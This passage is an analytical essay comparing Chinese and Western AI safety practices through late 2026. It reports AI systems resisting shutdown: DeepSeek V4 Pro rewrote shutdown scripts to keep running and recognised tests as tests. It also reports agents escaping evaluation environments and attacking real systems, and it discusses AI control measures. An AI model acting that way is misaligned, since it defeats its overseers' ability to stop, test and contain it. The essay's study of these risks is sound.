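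maximise development, subject to risk staying below the bottom line

The bottom-line approach treats safety as a limit on how far development can go, but not as something that competes with development below that limit. Zhou Bowen's AI-45° Law is more demanding because it requires safety to advance whenever capability does. Western capability thresholds, such as Anthropic's, are closer to the bottom-line approach, because a developer can proceed freely until a model reaches one. The important differences are where officials or companies draw the line and whether anyone checks if it has been crossed.

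CAICT, a government think tank, gives the clearest account of how Chinese officials might prioritize AI risks. According to Concordia AI, CAICT's November 2025 report ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are a medium priority because they are likely but not very harmful. Loss of control is a medium-to-low priority because CAICT considers it unlikely in the near term, though extremely harmful. CAICT still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation for it.

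Someone could accept all of CAICT's facts and still reject its ranking. Suppose a leak has a 90% chance of happening and does 5 units of harm, while loss of control has a 1% chance and does 1,000. The expected harm is 4.5 for the leak and 10 for loss of control. Many Western safety writers reason this way and would put loss of control first. CAICT gives more weight to what is likely soon, but that isn't unique to China either. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that policy shouldn't rest on estimates of such unlikely events, and that societies should build resilience instead.

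Chinese experts also disagreed with one another in late 2025. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-led a report for the World Internet Conference that discussed threats to human survival and proposed international procedures for halting dangerous experiments. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, cited leading scientists' warnings about misaligned superintelligence and wanted the State Council to have the power to suspend dangerous AI development. Huang Tiejun supported the pause in 2023, but his emphasis had changed by 2025, when he compared AI to a spear in an interview and said it was better to build stronger shields than to blunt the spear.

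CAICT says that Chinese and foreign safety tests use similar methods on different topics. Foreign tests tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, and Chinese ones on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. This is probably the best evidence of a national difference in research, but it only shows what institutions test for, and Chinese evaluators may test for compliance simply because the law requires it.

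### What developers do

Until the autumn of 2026, Chinese developers published much less about safety than the leading American companies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies from several countries promised to publish frameworks explaining when a model would be too dangerous to develop or release. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. It also described compliance elsewhere as patchy, so a fair comparison needs the proportion of signatories in each country that complied. There were so few Chinese signatories that one company could change the Chinese figure a great deal.

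In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed domestic commitments that closely resembled the Seoul ones. DeepSeek was not among the signatories of the expanded version the following July. Z.ai has since helped Concordia AI write a framework for open-weight models, but an industry-wide document fulfils a company's promise only if the company commits to following it for its own releases.

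Outside testing before release has been more common in the West, at least among the leaders. The British and American government institutes tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024. In China the practice spread quickly two years later. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column from December 2026, lists what several companies had done in recent weeks:

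- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with independent tests of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.
- DeepSeek paid an outside organisation to test whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Alibaba added safeguards to its newest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed.

These kinds of conduct are recent, and Western safety researchers had been asking for them. SemiAnalysis found that only 3.6% of Chinese releases had a published safety result, but that figure covers models up to mid-September, so it doesn't describe what these companies do now.

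The details of the DeepSeek test are public. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. According to the report, DeepSeek had no veto over the findings and the fee didn't depend on them. The assessment compares V4 Pro with its predecessor, with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 from two Chinese rivals, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest open and closed models in all five areas.

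The results on control were less reassuring. In shutdown tests, the model rewrote the shutdown scripts to keep running 40% of the time without extra guardrails and 12% of the time with them. The 12% figure offers no reassurance for a model with open weights, since anyone who downloads it can run it without the guardrails. The model also often recognised the shutdown tests as tests, so both percentages are uncertain guides to its behaviour in ordinary use. Attackers who adapted their methods to the model's defences reduced its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.

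Two of the benchmarks the evaluators name, Shutdown-Resistance and Agentic-Misalignment, share their names and subjects with well-known experiments by Palisade Research and Anthropic. If the tests come from those experiments, the evaluators used methods from Western safety research to check a leading Chinese company's product. But the report appeared in late November, more than three months after the August date in the model's name, so it can't have affected the decision to release the model.

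Concordia AI also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which applies common tests to leading models. Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold, as several models crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so some of the rise may reflect changes to the platform. Running the old and new models on the same tests would show how much of the rise remains.

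The monitor would be a better way to test for a difference between countries than a count of published documents, because a company can publish very little and still train a safe model. The analyst would compare Chinese and Western models of equal capability, looking at open and closed models separately. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so if the two kinds were mixed, any effect of open weights would look like a Chinese trait.

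Chinese developers' practice of releasing model weights partly follows an American example that many Western safety researchers had criticised. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that many Chinese laboratories initially built on Llama, whose weights Meta had released.

### The 2026 incidents as a shared test

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Researchers in both countries read about the attack, and OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports in Chinese as well as English. If the two communities think about risk differently, we would expect them to have drawn different lessons from it.

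Some of the Chinese coverage was nationalistic. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* describes state-led accounts on Weibo promoting hashtags about OpenAI losing control of its model and Hugging Face turning to a Chinese one for help. Hugging Face had used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack because the safeguards on commercial American models blocked the material. A Chinese cybersecurity think tank concluded that Chinese models were better than American ones at cyber defence. That claim goes too far, since Hugging Face seems to have used GLM-5.2 mostly to investigate what had already happened.

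Specialists paid more attention to the agents. Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, was struck by their persistence. A human hacker gives up after several hundred failures, but an agent can fail ten thousand times and needs to succeed only once, so AI has changed both the cost of an attack and the skill behind it. He called for strict limits on each agent's running time, computing power, permissions and network access, with automatic shutdown when it behaves abnormally. Huang Wenhong, at a research institute under the industry ministry, recommended treating every agent as a potential insider threat. Most of this advice would be familiar to an American specialist in AI control, the study of how to use systems that one can't trust.

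American opinion was also divided. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, argued against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models would do, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). He said the guardrails had hampered the defenders, which put him closer to Chinese state media than to Anthropic on this question.

The September calls to slow down produced a sharper split. After Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported moderating the pace of frontier development, *China Daily* called their support a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and *Global Times* wrote of a "Cold War playbook", as Channel NewsAsia reports. A state television commentary had already accused Anthropic of presenting commercial competition as a safety issue. Its author wanted a scientific definition of AI safety that both sides could accept,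 and objected to an American company setting the rules.

These writers objected to who would control a slowdown, which doesn't show that they think AI is safe. Other Chinese figures took the danger seriously without endorsing a pause. Two weeks before the editorials, Wang Lihong of the internet regulator had urged particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, co-wrote a recent company paper warning that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy", according to The Korea Times. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said that recursive self-improvement would require international cooperation.

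TC260's framework, released on the same day as the *China Daily* editorial, is more even-handed about the two countries' models than either newspaper. It lists faults in both closed and open models. Closed models have opaque rules and safeguards that outsiders can't easily check and users can't adjust. Users can remove or weaken the safeguards in open models, and the developer can't repair every copy. The framework also describes agents that develop an intention to attack while pursuing a legitimate task. But it isn't binding, and it includes no request for developers to slow down.

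This test has an obvious weakness because the agents that attacked were American and the model that helped was Chinese, so people in China could discuss the danger with little harm to themselves. An incident with a Chinese model is a useful check. When researchers said that Kimi K3 had escaped a British testing environment in August, Moonshot didn't respond to Reuters' questions, whereas OpenAI published a technical report on its own agents. Moonshot then limited the hacking ability of a later model. The incidents were very different in scale, since OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, so the difference in openness may have little to do with nationality.

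The Chinese company Z.ai delayed the full release of GLM-5.3's weights for safety, conducting security reviews and releasing the weights in stages. It also disclosed that its models had found more than 2,400 software flaws, over 1,000 of them high-risk or critical, according to Axios. A delay gives people time to repair such flaws before attackers can use the model to find them. OpenAI similarly released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019. Anthropic went further in 2026 by not releasing Claude Mythos Preview to the public.

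### Regulation, chips, business and distance from the frontier

Several explanations besides culture fit these facts, and they make different predictions.

Chinese developers test so much for content because their government requires it. They also complied when told to wait in 2023, delaying their chatbots for months while the internet regulator finished its rules. If the government required tests of dangerous capabilities, they would presumably run those too. Officials have announced plans for legislation covering AI from development to retirement, so the recent reports may be preparation for rules the companies expect.

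Some of the pressure may come from Europe. EU law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risk", the phrase in the title of the DeepSeek report. The EU's code of practice lists four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Concordia AI, which the European AI Office had selected for a workshop on outside evaluators, tested the same areas except radiological and nuclear weapons. This does not prove that DeepSeek had European customers in mind. But Yoshua Bengio helped lead the drafting of the code, so Western safety ideas could have changed what DeepSeek tested without persuading anyone there.

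A shortage of computing power could affect both how much companies test their models and whether they release the weights. Every chip that runs a safety test is unavailable for training or for customers. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese AI as building around this constraint in safety as well as in hardware and open models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) presents open weights as a deliberate response to a computing deficit that, by Chinese founders' estimates, leaves the country about two years behind. Open weights also give Chinese chipmakers models to optimise their hardware for. If this explanation is right, companies with more chips should test more and release fewer weights, whatever their country.

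A company's commercial position should also affect how open it is. A company that is behind can attract users by giving its model away, while the leader has more to lose. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* describes how China has benefited from DeepSeek's and Alibaba's open models, which put Chinese technology into products around the world. Alibaba keeps its strongest model closed, which fits the commercial explanation better than a shared Chinese belief in openness, since that belief should apply to the best models too. Beijing's support for open models has limits, and Cheung and Wang expect officials to allow free release of basic models, require security reviews for frontier models and keep the most sensitive ones within China.

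Mistral, the French developer of open models, would make a good comparison because it is Western but its commercial position is closer to Z.ai's than to Anthropic's. If its safety practices also resemble Z.ai's, nationality probably matters less than the need to win users from a richer competitor.

Eric Xu of Huawei attributed the difference to distance from the frontier, suggesting that Chinese companies might have to speed up before they could feel the risks. A strict version of this explanation is hard to defend, because DeepSeek initially did less safety testing than OpenAI even though its model was similarly or more capable. In March 2023, OpenAI published a report on GPT-4 that included outside tests of whether early versions could gather resources and copy themselves. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was better at mathematics and programming, but its accompanying paper had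 no comparable tests. DeepSeek added a safety evaluation to the version that *Nature* published that September, after peer review.

A company's caution may depend on its position relative to its rivals. In 2023, OpenAI didn't know what a model like GPT-4 might do once millions of people had it. DeepSeek could see that people had used stronger models for months without a catastrophe. Meta and xAI, which were also behind the leaders in 2025, received poor grades as well. If so, Chinese companies should become more cautious as they catch up, and an American company that falls behind should become less cautious.

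The changes of autumn 2026 fit all four explanations. Chinese models had become more capable, officials were preparing legislation, American agents had attacked a real company, and Chinese firms had more business to protect. Culture fits less well, because a deep national attitude to risk shouldn't change in a few months. The order in which companies acted might help separate the causes. An analyst could compare the date of each developer's first outside test of dangerous capabilities with the developer's access to chips, foreign sales, exposure to regulators and distance from the best model at the time. With about a dozen companies in each country, the results would be rough, but they would include cases that national averages hide, such as a Chinese company that tested early and an American one that still hadn't.
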